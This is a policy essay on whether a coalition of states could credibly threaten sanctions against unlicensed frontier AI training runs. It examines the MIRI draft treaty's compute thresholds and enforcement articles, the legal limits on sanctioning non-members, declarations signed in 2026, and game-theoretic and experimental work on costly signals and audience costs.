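# Could a Coalition Credibly Threaten Sanctions Against Unlicensed Frontier AI Training?

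## What would the coalition punish, and does any such pledge exist?

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. A developer passes a huge body of data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Engineers size a run by its FLOP, the total count of arithmetic operations it uses. (Elsewhere the same letters often mean operations per second, which is a speed. Here they always mean a total.)

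Several proposals for controlling advanced AI would require official approval for the largest training runs and have a group of states punish anyone who proceeds without it. Their proponents mostly fear that some developer will build a system nobody can control, and they think one state's restraint achieves little while others carry on. The proposals therefore rely on the threat of punishment to constrain states and companies that would rather ignore the rule.

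An unlicensed run is a training run above an agreed size that lacks the approval the coalition requires, whether or not the state hosting it has joined. The coalition is the set of states that have jointly pledged to punish such runs. The target is the state, or the company together with its host state, that the coalition wants to stop. Sanctions are non-military penalties such as trade bans, export controls, asset freezes and exclusion from finance.

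Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a penalty for it. Compellence means using a threat or a penalty to make a target stop or undo something it has already begun. One pledge can serve both purposes, since it deters until training starts and has to compel after that. Credibility is the target's estimate of how likely the coalition is to impose the penalty, so a coalition can fully intend to carry out its pledge and still have very little credibility.

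### Why a licence can turn on size

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. Developers need the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and must accept monitoring. Runs below 10^22 FLOP require neither. The draft therefore offers licences only for the middle band, and any run above 10^24 FLOP would be unlicensed.

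These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Companies in both of the draft's leading countries had already finished runs at four or five times the limit before anyone proposed it. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

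The size of a training run makes a workable trigger because an authority can estimate it in two independent ways. The first uses the model and its data. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for every token (a word or word fragment) in the data, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text takes about 10^24 FLOP. The second multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the time they run. A developer can misstate the first figure fairly easily, but the second leaves physical traces because the chips are expensive and specialised, a frontier run needs thousands of them, and few firms can make them. Scher and colleagues base their verification plan on these traces. The coalition finds existing chips, tracks new ones from the factory,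 and monitors what owners do with them, at first by giving inspectors continuous physical access.

The draft also prohibits any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, to stop owners from using small clusters to avoid monitoring. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100 in processing speed, which lets a regulator count different kinds of hardware in a single unit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

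An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a developer gets half of that in practice, sixteen chips, the limit for an unmonitored cluster, reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 FLOP in about four years. The owner of such a cluster could therefore legally own the chips and cross the lower threshold, but would need years to reach the upper one unless many owners pooled their machines over a network (the draft also prohibits some forms of distributed training). A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days.

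A fixed limit on training size becomes less effective as methods improve. Better algorithms and data keep raising the capability a developer can get from a given number of FLOP, and Scher and colleagues expect a model trained at the Strict Threshold some years from now to be more capable than one trained at that scale today, perhaps much more. Their draft therefore restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence and lets the coalition's technical staff revise the thresholds, subject to a political veto. Both measures complicate the threat of sanctions. A state can count chips from purchase records and power use, but a research project may involve a few people and ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that the research restrictions are hard to verify. Revising the thresholds also gives a target more room to dispute that it crossed one. The case for sanctions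 is clearest where someone has run a very large cluster for a long time without permission, and most of what follows concerns that case.

### The enforcement articles of the MIRI draft

The United States and China are the only initial members of the draft's Executive Council, which governs the agreement and could later admit other powerful states. A subordinate Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, receives declarations, sets standards and coordinates inspections. Other parties may suggest amendments, but the Council decides by consensus. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who now holds power over AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

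Enforcement runs through Articles X to XII, with Article XV covering states that leave. Laid out in order of severity, the steps look like this:

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query (Article XI) | Any party | The accused party acknowledges the concern within 36 hours and explains itself within 5 days |
| Challenge inspection (Article X) | Executive Council, by consensus | The host opens the suspected site within 24 hours; no party faces more than 20 inspections a year |
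| Finding of a violation (Article XI) | Executive Council | The Council can require extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions |
| Pressure short of force (Article XII) | Individual parties | Trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council |
| Protective Actions (Article XII) | Individual parties | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, military strikes on AI hardware |

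Under Articles XI and XII, the Council can "call for sanctions" and a party "may" take Protective Actions, but neither article obliges any state to impose a penalty. The draft follows the Chemical Weapons Convention here, whose bodies can recommend measures and refer a grave case to the United Nations. The lack of obligation matters a great deal for credibility, because a government outside the coalition could learn from the draft which penalties the members consider legitimate, but much less about which ones it would actually face.

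Article XII places sanctions before force, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A large training run nearing completion is time-sensitive almost by definition, so in most serious cases a party could plausibly argue that it had no time for sanctions. Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines measured in hours and days will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security is at stake. Whether the deadlines are short enough depends on the breakout time, which is how long it takes a party to complete the forbidden system after deciding to violate the agreement.

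A Protective Action must be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at preventing superintelligence. The acting state must publish a statement naming the activities and assets it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased. Other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation and not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a party that overstepped. Publishing the stopping conditions makes sense for compellence, since a target has little reason to give in if the penalty will continue regardless. The draft doesn't require such a statement for sanctions, although it seems it would help there just as much.

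Scher and colleagues note that similar treaties usually leave the prospect of force unspoken. They spell it out because they regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think clear incentives deter better. This is a reasonable argument that a target would know what it faces, but it does less to show that members would follow through, because they give up almost nothing by writing down a permission.

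Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which states with advanced chips would refuse to export them to any country whose regulation of frontier AI lacks international certification. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the MIRI draft, governments decide what to do after someone trains an AI system and others find out. Belfield's scheme would instead deny a state chips by default until its regulation is certified. Members would not have to gather the will to act in a crisis, but they would have to keep refusing sales year after year. The scheme also has little hold over a state that already owns enough chips or can make its own.

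### Four different targets

"Sanctions against unlicensed training" sounds like one policy, but the threat meets quite different obstacles depending on who is training.

A member state that cheats is the simplest case on paper. It has consented to inspections, its large clusters are already in monitored facilities, and Article XI provides a procedure for accusing it. Its obvious way out is to withdraw, but Article XV requires 12 months' notice. During that time the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. A government that is leaving in order to train has an obvious motive to ignore them. The commentary on the article acknowledges this problem and cites North Korea, which withdrew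 from the NPT, accepted UN sanctions as a consequence, and continued its nuclear programme.

Non-members have promised nothing, yet the MIRI plan fails without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced on the rest of the world would likely gain a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. They expect a coalition with both powers in it to attract nearly every other state through political weight and offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and they mention economic sanctions for cases where the offers fail. Sanctions would thus be used both to press reluctant states to join and to punish those that train. The draft provides few ways to deal with a state that stays out. Article X encourages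 parties to gather intelligence on non-members but does not oblige them to, and the Council may ask a non-member for information. The clarification procedure, with its fixed deadlines, applies only between parties.

When a company is inside a member state, international sanctions are at most a backup. The host government can fine the firm, jail its executives or cut off its electricity, and the coalition's threat is meant to make sure it does. Article IX of the draft requires each party to punish its own researchers and organisations for prohibited research, severely enough to deter them. The draft also covers a firm in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, and it makes each of the three states responsible for its own part.

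Some critics would start with domestic punishment and leave a treaty for later. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that negotiating a world agreement takes years while the companies carry on. He thinks prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, under existing European rules and computer-crime laws, would quickly end reckless behaviour. He has a point about speed, and a government needs no partners to punish a firm on its own territory. But his remedy works only if the host government wants to use it. If that government shelters or owns the firm, the case becomes one of the other three.

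The draft has the most trouble dealing with violations by the coalition's own leaders. The United States and China host most frontier development, so an illegal run is most likely to happen in one of them. A challenge inspection needs consensus in a council where both sit. Article XI sets out no voting rule of its own for finding a violation, and in a council of two, a majority would need the accused's vote unless some other rule made the accused abstain. Scher and colleagues work around this problem by giving the two powers ways to act against each other. Each runs its own verification effort, receives everything the technical body knows, and could take Protective Actions on its own evidence, subject to later review. The commentary also suggests that the two could install mutual kill switches in their chip clusters, so that each could permanently shut down the other's. If these measures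 restrained either leader, it would be mainly through fear of the other, and the wider coalition's pledge would add little.

### What the law allows against a state that never signed

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) codifies the rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. A non-member that hosted a training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore breach no obligation under the MIRI draft.

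Members could still hurt it lawfully. States are largely free to choose whom they trade with, and lawyers use the word retorsion for unfriendly acts that breach no obligation, such as refusing to sell chips, denying visas, or ending aid. The limits come mainly from other treaties the two sides have signed with each other. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to treat the American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervention in another state's affairs, but found that it violated a commercial treaty between the two countries. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules contain a security exception that a coalition would surely invoke, though WTO members dispute how much it covers.

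Harsher sanctions may themselves break an obligation to the target, for instance by seizing property protected by state immunity. The sanctioning state then normally has to show that the target broke international law first. Training a model in defiance of a treaty the target never joined does not clearly break international law. The Security Council can remove this difficulty because its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind all UN members, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision.

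In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as precedent. Under it, the Security Council sanctioned North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, despite its withdrawal from the NPT. This is good evidence that leaving a treaty gives no immunity from the Security Council, but it doesn't support the idea that treaty members acquire rights over an outsider by agreeing among themselves. The same gap affects the draft's Article XII, which bases pre-emptive strikes on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 refers to an armed attack against a state, and extending it to a neighbour's data centre is a large and contested step. Ordinary trade sanctions don't depend on that reading, so they are much easier to defend in court against a state that never signed.

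### What governments have signed so far

As of early December 2026, no group of states had publicly pledged to punish unlicensed training runs. Governments signed several documents about frontier AI that autumn, and some could be mistaken at first glance for the start of such a pledge.

The closest thing to such a pledge is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September 2026. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN member states to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared this body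 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The strongest action in that request is to "convene", and the text mentions no penalty for anyone. Its thresholds concern a model's capabilities, which an evaluator can usually establish only once the model exists, whereas a FLOP limit applies before training starts. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the Call is not binding, specifies no technical thresholds and creates no agency. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders do not explicitly ask for a slowdown either.

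Press reports disagree about how many countries signed. The Finnish page of 21 September carries 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries from the Dutch government's version. A late signature may explain the difference, since the statement stayed open for endorsement. The absences matter more than the exact count. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed, and the MIRI draft would put the first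 two in charge.

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of a newer and narrower document, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Some of the firms that a licensing regime would have to police have therefore endorsed outside evaluation in principle, but they have not accepted a ceiling. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text contains no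 shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

Britain has made two statements of intention about broader international AI governance. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, as Stanciuc also reported. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, lists international governance as a subject on which the two countries intend to cooperate.

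The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November looks more promising at first, because the United States did sign it and its signatories can exert economic pressure. It grew out of Pax Silica, an American initiative announced in December 2025 to secure supplies of silicon and other minerals used in semiconductors, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. Ten states signed the declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers throughout to "super intelligence", the US government's official name for AI since an executive order by President Donald Trump. It proposes five working groups, whose subjects include innovation-friendly policy frameworks, supply chains and security.

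The signatories want to protect the supply chain. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* describes two categories they want to keep from hostile actors: sensitive technologies (goods, software, materials and knowledge) and critical infrastructure such as ports, communications and energy networks. The text reaffirms cooperation on enforcement, but the policies to be enforced are each state's own and are meant to keep outsiders from acquiring technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Nothing in the declaration's stated aims would require a developer in California or Abu Dhabi to ask permission for a training run, and one of the five working groups exists to promote wider use of AI.

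Still, this is roughly the kind of club that Belfield's agreement would need, a group of states used to deciding together who may have advanced chips. But the ten do not include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, or the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Few of them have asked for verification either. Only Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are also on the Finnish list of 21 September, and none of the six states behind the Paris Call signed in San Francisco. A coalition able to punish unlicensed runs would need this group's leverage as well as the aims of the states asking for verification.

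The companies' own commitments do not fill this gap. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures in September, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, responded that voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Even this modest request had doubters. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. A few days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue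 AI systems. Less than three weeks earlier, the European Commission's president had signed the September Call.

The whole MIRI design depends on the United States and China, and their talks have moved slowly. The Straits Times reported that senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September, four days before a planned meeting between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, and pledged to discuss AI safety further. The two presidents later met in Shenzhen and reached limited understandings, but they did not agree on a size limit for training runs or a joint penalty for exceeding one.

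## When should a threat of sanctions be believed?

Suppose a coalition published a pledge to punish unlicensed runs. A government thinking of hosting one would have to guess what the members would do once training was under way. The simplest model of this guess is a game with two moves. The government, as the target of the threat, first chooses whether to train. If it trains and the coalition finds out, the coalition chooses whether to impose sanctions. Game theorists solve such a game backwards, by working out what the second player would do when its turn comes and then what the first player would do knowing that.

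### Solving the game backwards

The coalition decides whether to impose sanctions only after the run has begun, when its threat has already failed to deter the developer. Let B be the value to the coalition of imposing sanctions at that point, which might come from stopping the run or deterring the next developer. Let K be what the sanctions would cost the members themselves in lost trade and higher prices. The coalition will impose sanctions only if B exceeds K, however badly it wanted to prevent the run. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, wrote that threats in general have a "built-in implausibility" because carrying them out usually hurts the person who made them.

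In *Military Threats*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev solves a similar game about war, in which a state that makes a threat and then backs down also loses reputation. If the coalition faces the same kind of loss, A, it punishes when B + A exceeds K. If B is 30 and K is 50, a coalition that loses nothing by backing down lets the run proceed, while one that would lose 25 imposes sanctions. Most advice on making threats believable involves raising A or lowering K.

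The target compares what it gains by training with what it can expect to lose. Let G be the gain and L the loss that sanctions would cause. Let q be the chance that the coalition detects the run and π the chance, as the target sees it, that sanctions follow detection. The threat deters the target when

q × π × L > G

In this model, π is the credibility of the threat. If G = 100, L = 250 and q = 0.8, the target expects to lose 0.8 × π × 250, or 200π, which exceeds G only if π is above 0.5. G and L can be in any unit because only their ratio matters.

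Punishment can deter without being certain. As Slantchev recounts, Ellsberg used the term "critical risk" for the highest chance of punishment a target will tolerate. Here it is G divided by L, or 0.4, so the chance of detecting a run (q) times the chance of punishing a detected run (π) has to exceed 0.4. If q falls to 0.5, π has to exceed 0.8. If q falls below 0.4, the coalition can't deter this target even by punishing every run it finds.

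The gain can also rise over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. After one developer demonstrates a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, and more actors find it worth acquiring. If the system in the example is worth 150 to the target and costs 50 to build, halving the cost raises G to 125 and the necessary π to 0.625.

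The condition assumes that the target keeps the whole gain even after sanctions begin, which is too pessimistic if sanctions would make it abandon the run halfway. It also assumes that a target that refrains will not be sanctioned. If the coalition wrongly accused one innocent state in ten and treated it like a guilty one, refraining would protect the target less, and π would have to exceed about 0.57. A coalition therefore has to convince the target both that it will punish a violation and that it will leave a compliant state alone.

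If the target knew B, A and K exactly, π would be either 0 or 1. In practice it has to guess, and it may believe a bluff or doubt a genuine threat. Slantchev distinguishes a genuine threat, which its maker would carry out, from one that the other side merely believes. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, France gave way because it thought he would fight, although he would have withdrawn if the French had resisted. In 1939 Britain and France did mean to fight, but their threat failed to deter him.

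### What a signature tells the target

Suppose the target begins by thinking that one coalition in four, of the kind it faces, would really enforce its pledge. Then it reads the joint declaration. How far π should move depends on how many coalitions with no intention of enforcing would have issued the same text. Let b be that share. If every willing coalition signs, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new estimate of

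0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × b)

Game theorists call a bare declaration cheap talk. A coalition loses nothing by issuing or abandoning one, and it might deter the target, so an unwilling coalition would sign too. That makes b equal to 1 and leaves the estimate at 0.25, so the target expects to lose 50 by training, against a gain of 100.

The same reasoning applies to each member. A government that would never cut off trade with the target can still sign, perhaps to stay on good terms with the other signatories. The MIRI draft makes this easy because its penalties are optional.

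Slantchev gives an example in which a threat does carry some information. States differ in how much they value a disputed prize. Only the top quarter would fight for it, but the top half threaten to, because a third of the states that would not fight hope to get away with a bluff (b in the formula above is one third). A threat therefore raises the opponent's estimate of the chance that a state is willing to fight from 25 per cent to 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the target in the licensing example would be exactly undecided, with 100 to gain and 100 to lose. To deter it, the coalition needs a kind of pledge that fewer than a third of unwilling coalitions would copy.

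The target can't solve the problem by taking declarations at face value, because this would only encourage more bluffing. But its doubts hurt both sides when the coalition is willing to impose sanctions. A target that puts π at 0.25 will train. If the coalition in fact punishes every run it detects, the target gains 100 but has an expected loss of 200, and the members lose K whenever they impose sanctions. A willing coalition therefore has a good reason to spend money on proving that it is willing.

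A coalition may mean a threat even if the threat is easy to make. A successful threat never has to be carried out, and governments have sometimes got their way by threatening sanctions they never had to impose. A coalition that fully intends to punish therefore gives up no more by making the threat than one that is bluffing. The target can't tell from the declaration whether the coalition is bluffing, so it relies on what it already believed about the coalition's interests. Those beliefs are sometimes enough to make the threat credible. Slantchev quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California. If the target already believes that the members regard an unlicensed run as a threat to their survival, π may be above 0.5 before anyone signs anything. The declaration can still help by stating where the limit lies and what the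 penalties are.

People also seem to believe costless threats more than the theory suggests they should. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Kai Quek (2020) asked American adults about an imaginary country that threatens war over territory, and 54 per cent found the threat credible even when it had cost the country nothing. In his earlier experiments with games played for money, a costless threat deterred 51 per cent of an online sample and 56 per cent of a sample at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These players had little at stake and no intelligence service to tell them about their opponent. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what a government would do, but they make it harder to assume that a target would ignore a bare declaration.

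### Four ways to make a threat costly

A costly signal is an act that a state would find too costly to take if it were unwilling to carry out its threat. It lowers b in the formula. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (James Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds. A leader who ties his hands arranges to be punished later, usually by his own public, if he doesn't follow through. A leader who sinks costs spends money up front, for example by mobilising troops, and can't recover it whatever happens next.

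Quek noticed that Fearon's two kinds differ in two ways at once. The sender pays either now or later, and the payment either depends on what it does afterwards or doesn't. This makes four combinations, and he named the missing two installment costs and reducible costs. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has applied all four to AI. Many of its examples are ways for a government or company to show that it will behave responsibly, such as public commitments to test models or accounting tools for chips in data centres. A coalition that wants to show it will punish somebody else needs slightly different ones:

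| Mechanism | When the coalition pays | A possible form for AI licensing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it fails to punish | A sanctions law passed in advance, which a leader can set aside only in public |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building an inspectorate and moving members' own chip clusters to monitored sites |
| Installment costs | In the future, whatever it does | Paying for inspections and chip tracking year after year |
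| Reducible costs | At once, but punishing recovers some of the value | Mines, refineries and factories that could replace trade with likely targets |

First, each member's parliament could pass a statute listing the penalties for any state that hosts an unlicensed run, such as a ban on chip exports and exclusion from the member's banks. The government would have to impose them within 30 days of a finding by the coalition's inspectors, unless the head of government signed and published a waiver. (A stricter version would start the penalties automatically and allow no waiver.) A leader who could otherwise avoid sanctions by doing nothing would have to put his name to the decision. If this raises A from 0 to 25, the coalition in the earlier example would punish the run instead of letting it pass.

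A parliament can repeal such a law, and leaders who sign waivers routinely soon face no consequences for doing so. The target can also use a published list of penalties to work out what to stockpile and which bank accounts to empty, so the law may lower L while it raises π. In the example, if L stayed at 250, a law that raised π from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the expected loss from 80 to 120 and deter the target. If the target used the warning to cut L to 200, the expected loss would be 96, and the target would train.

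Sunk costs don't change B, A or K. They make a threat more believable only if a member unwilling to impose sanctions would refuse to pay them. That is plausible for a government that doesn't much care whether anyone trains a dangerous system, since it is unlikely to build an inspectorate just to look serious. It is less plausible for a government that fears the system as much as any other but sells a third of its exports to the target. That government would gladly pay for an inspectorate if doing so might stop the training run, but would still balk at sanctions. Sunk costs therefore help the target tell which members care, but it mainly wants to know which members could bear the lost trade.

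In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) found a similar problem with promises when they examined how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. Sunk costs work badly as a signal of restraint, because an aggressive government can bear them as easily as a restrained one and has even more to gain from looking restrained. Threats of sanctions are somewhat easier to make credible, since at least some of the members unwilling to impose sanctions would be merely indifferent, and so would have less to gain from looking willing.

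Installment costs have a similar limitation, and the target may also doubt that later governments will keep paying. Quek points out that a sender may need to tie its hands to make the future payments believable. Installment costs are still useful to a coalition that has to stay convincing for decades, because each annual budget gives the target new evidence of whether the members still care. That evidence can also weaken the threat, for example if a parliament halves the inspection budget.

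Reducible costs lower K directly. Quek's standard example is a government building bomb shelters, which are expensive at the time but reduce the harm a later war would do to its people. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States evacuated the families of its personnel from the Guantánamo naval base in Cuba, and Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Both steps made the threat of war more believable without improving the United States' chance of winning one. A coalition member enforcing AI licensing could similarly prepare to do without the target's goods. For example, a member that depends on the target for a refined metal could pay for a refinery elsewhere. If this lowers K from 50 to 25, sanctions become worth imposing at a B of 30, even if the member would lose no honour or votes by backing down.

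If the member moves its purchases to the new refinery straight away, the target loses those sales before it has done anything wrong, and the coalition has less trade left to cut off, so L falls along with K. Spare capacity and stockpiles avoid this problem because the member keeps buying from the target until it imposes sanctions. They are harder to defend in a budget, though, because they sit idle most of the time.

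Ellsberg suggested putting up forfeits, and Patell and Guest discuss a modern version in which a state places assets in escrow. Coalition members could each pay a deposit into a common fund and lose it if they failed to impose sanctions when the rules required them. If members recovered their deposits only by punishing someone, they would lose them whenever deterrence worked, and might look for violations to punish. The fund could avoid this by repaying all members on a fixed date unless they had failed to impose required sanctions.

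In practice one act often combines several of the four kinds of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, shows that mobilising an army both sinks costs, because the money is already spent, and ties hands, because the state is now more likely to win. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff by sinking costs or tying hands, but in Slantchev's, where one act does both, they can. A target that saw a coalition build refineries and pass laws would therefore still have some reason to doubt its threat.

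### How much a signal has to cost

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about one kind of signal, costing 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated the chance that the imaginary country would carry out its threat from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
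| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In the first three rows, a cheap signal did no better than a free one (the small drops could be due to chance). Expensive signals clearly raised credibility for sunk costs and tied hands, and may have done so for installment costs. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both price levels. A cheap signal may fail because it reveals that the sender wasn't willing to send a bigger one, an explanation Quek attributes to Fearon. A coalition that opened a small inspection office as proof of its resolve might therefore gain no credibility.

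Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The four free threats should have similar ratings, but these range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording evidently mattered. Participants in the tied-hands group read that carrying out the threat would cost the country nothing, which is itself a reason to expect it to act. Those in the reducible-costs group read that the country would recover its whole outlay by acting, far more than it could recover from any refinery. The participants also judged a threat of war by one country, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for a threat of sanctions by twenty.

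### Do leaders pay for backing down?

Tying hands depends on audience costs, the penalties leaders face from voters or other governments if they make a threat and then back down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands also brings a greater risk of war. For sanctions, the corresponding danger is that coalition members would have to fight a trade war they would by then prefer to avoid.

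*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) provides some direct evidence that decision-makers read such signals as the theory expects. It reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs made the politicians, and the public, judge a state more resolved.

Historians have been more skeptical of audience costs. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Dan Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) goes further and argues that states do almost the reverse of what Fearon advises, avoiding tied hands because they fear that a binding commitment will drag them into the wrong war. They write flexible language into their treaties and prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free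 to stay out.

The two findings are compatible, since an experiment can show that a signal works when sent even if history shows that governments seldom send it. For a licensing coalition, getting governments to send the signal seems a more serious problem than whether it works. The permissive wording of the MIRI draft is what Reiter would predict, and any parliament drafting a sanctions law would come under pressure to add a broad waiver. However, Reiter limits his claim to commitments to go to war, and says that actors will tie their hands more readily where credibility matters more to them than flexibility. Unwanted sanctions are harmful, but a government can lift them, whereas it can't undo a lost war. Binding sanctions laws are therefore less far-fetched than binding promises to fight.

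Voters might not punish a leader for waiving such a law. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. A waiver could easily seem beneficial, since sanctions raise prices and deprive exporters of customers, while the danger from a training run abroad is hard for voters to see. Voters would be more likely to be angry if the run had already caused visible harm, but by then deterrence would have failed. China doesn't hold competitive national elections. Quek notes that recent research finds audience costs in authoritarian states too, but a foreign government may find it harder to judge how large they are.

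### Does past behaviour build a reputation?

A target might also judge the coalition by what its members did last time. Schelling thought a reputation for action was among the few things worth fighting for, and Reiter describes the resulting view that a state which abandons one ally damages its standing with all the others. On this view, punishing an early violator adds to B the value of every later run that the punishment deters.

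Other political scientists doubt that leaders reason this way. Daryl Press studied the crises that preceded the Second World War and the later ones over Berlin and Cuba, and concluded that leaders judged threats by their opponents' current power and interests and paid little attention to earlier retreats. But in a 2015 statistical study, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that countries that had backed down in past disputes were more likely to face new challenges. They disagree with Press partly because they used a different kind of evidence. Leaders may seldom mention reputation in a crisis because they took it into account when they decided whether to start one.

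A licensing coalition would at first have little record of punishing unlicensed training. Its members have imposed sanctions over invasions, nuclear tests and coups, but a target could reasonably think they would care less about a training run. The coalition may also have less reason to build a reputation for toughness. In laboratory games, Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter found that people invested more in looking tough when they expected the game to be repeated many times. Frontier training has few possible violators, and one successful run might leave no later rounds. Patell and Guest make the related, more general point that a country with overwhelming AI might no longer care how other states treat it.

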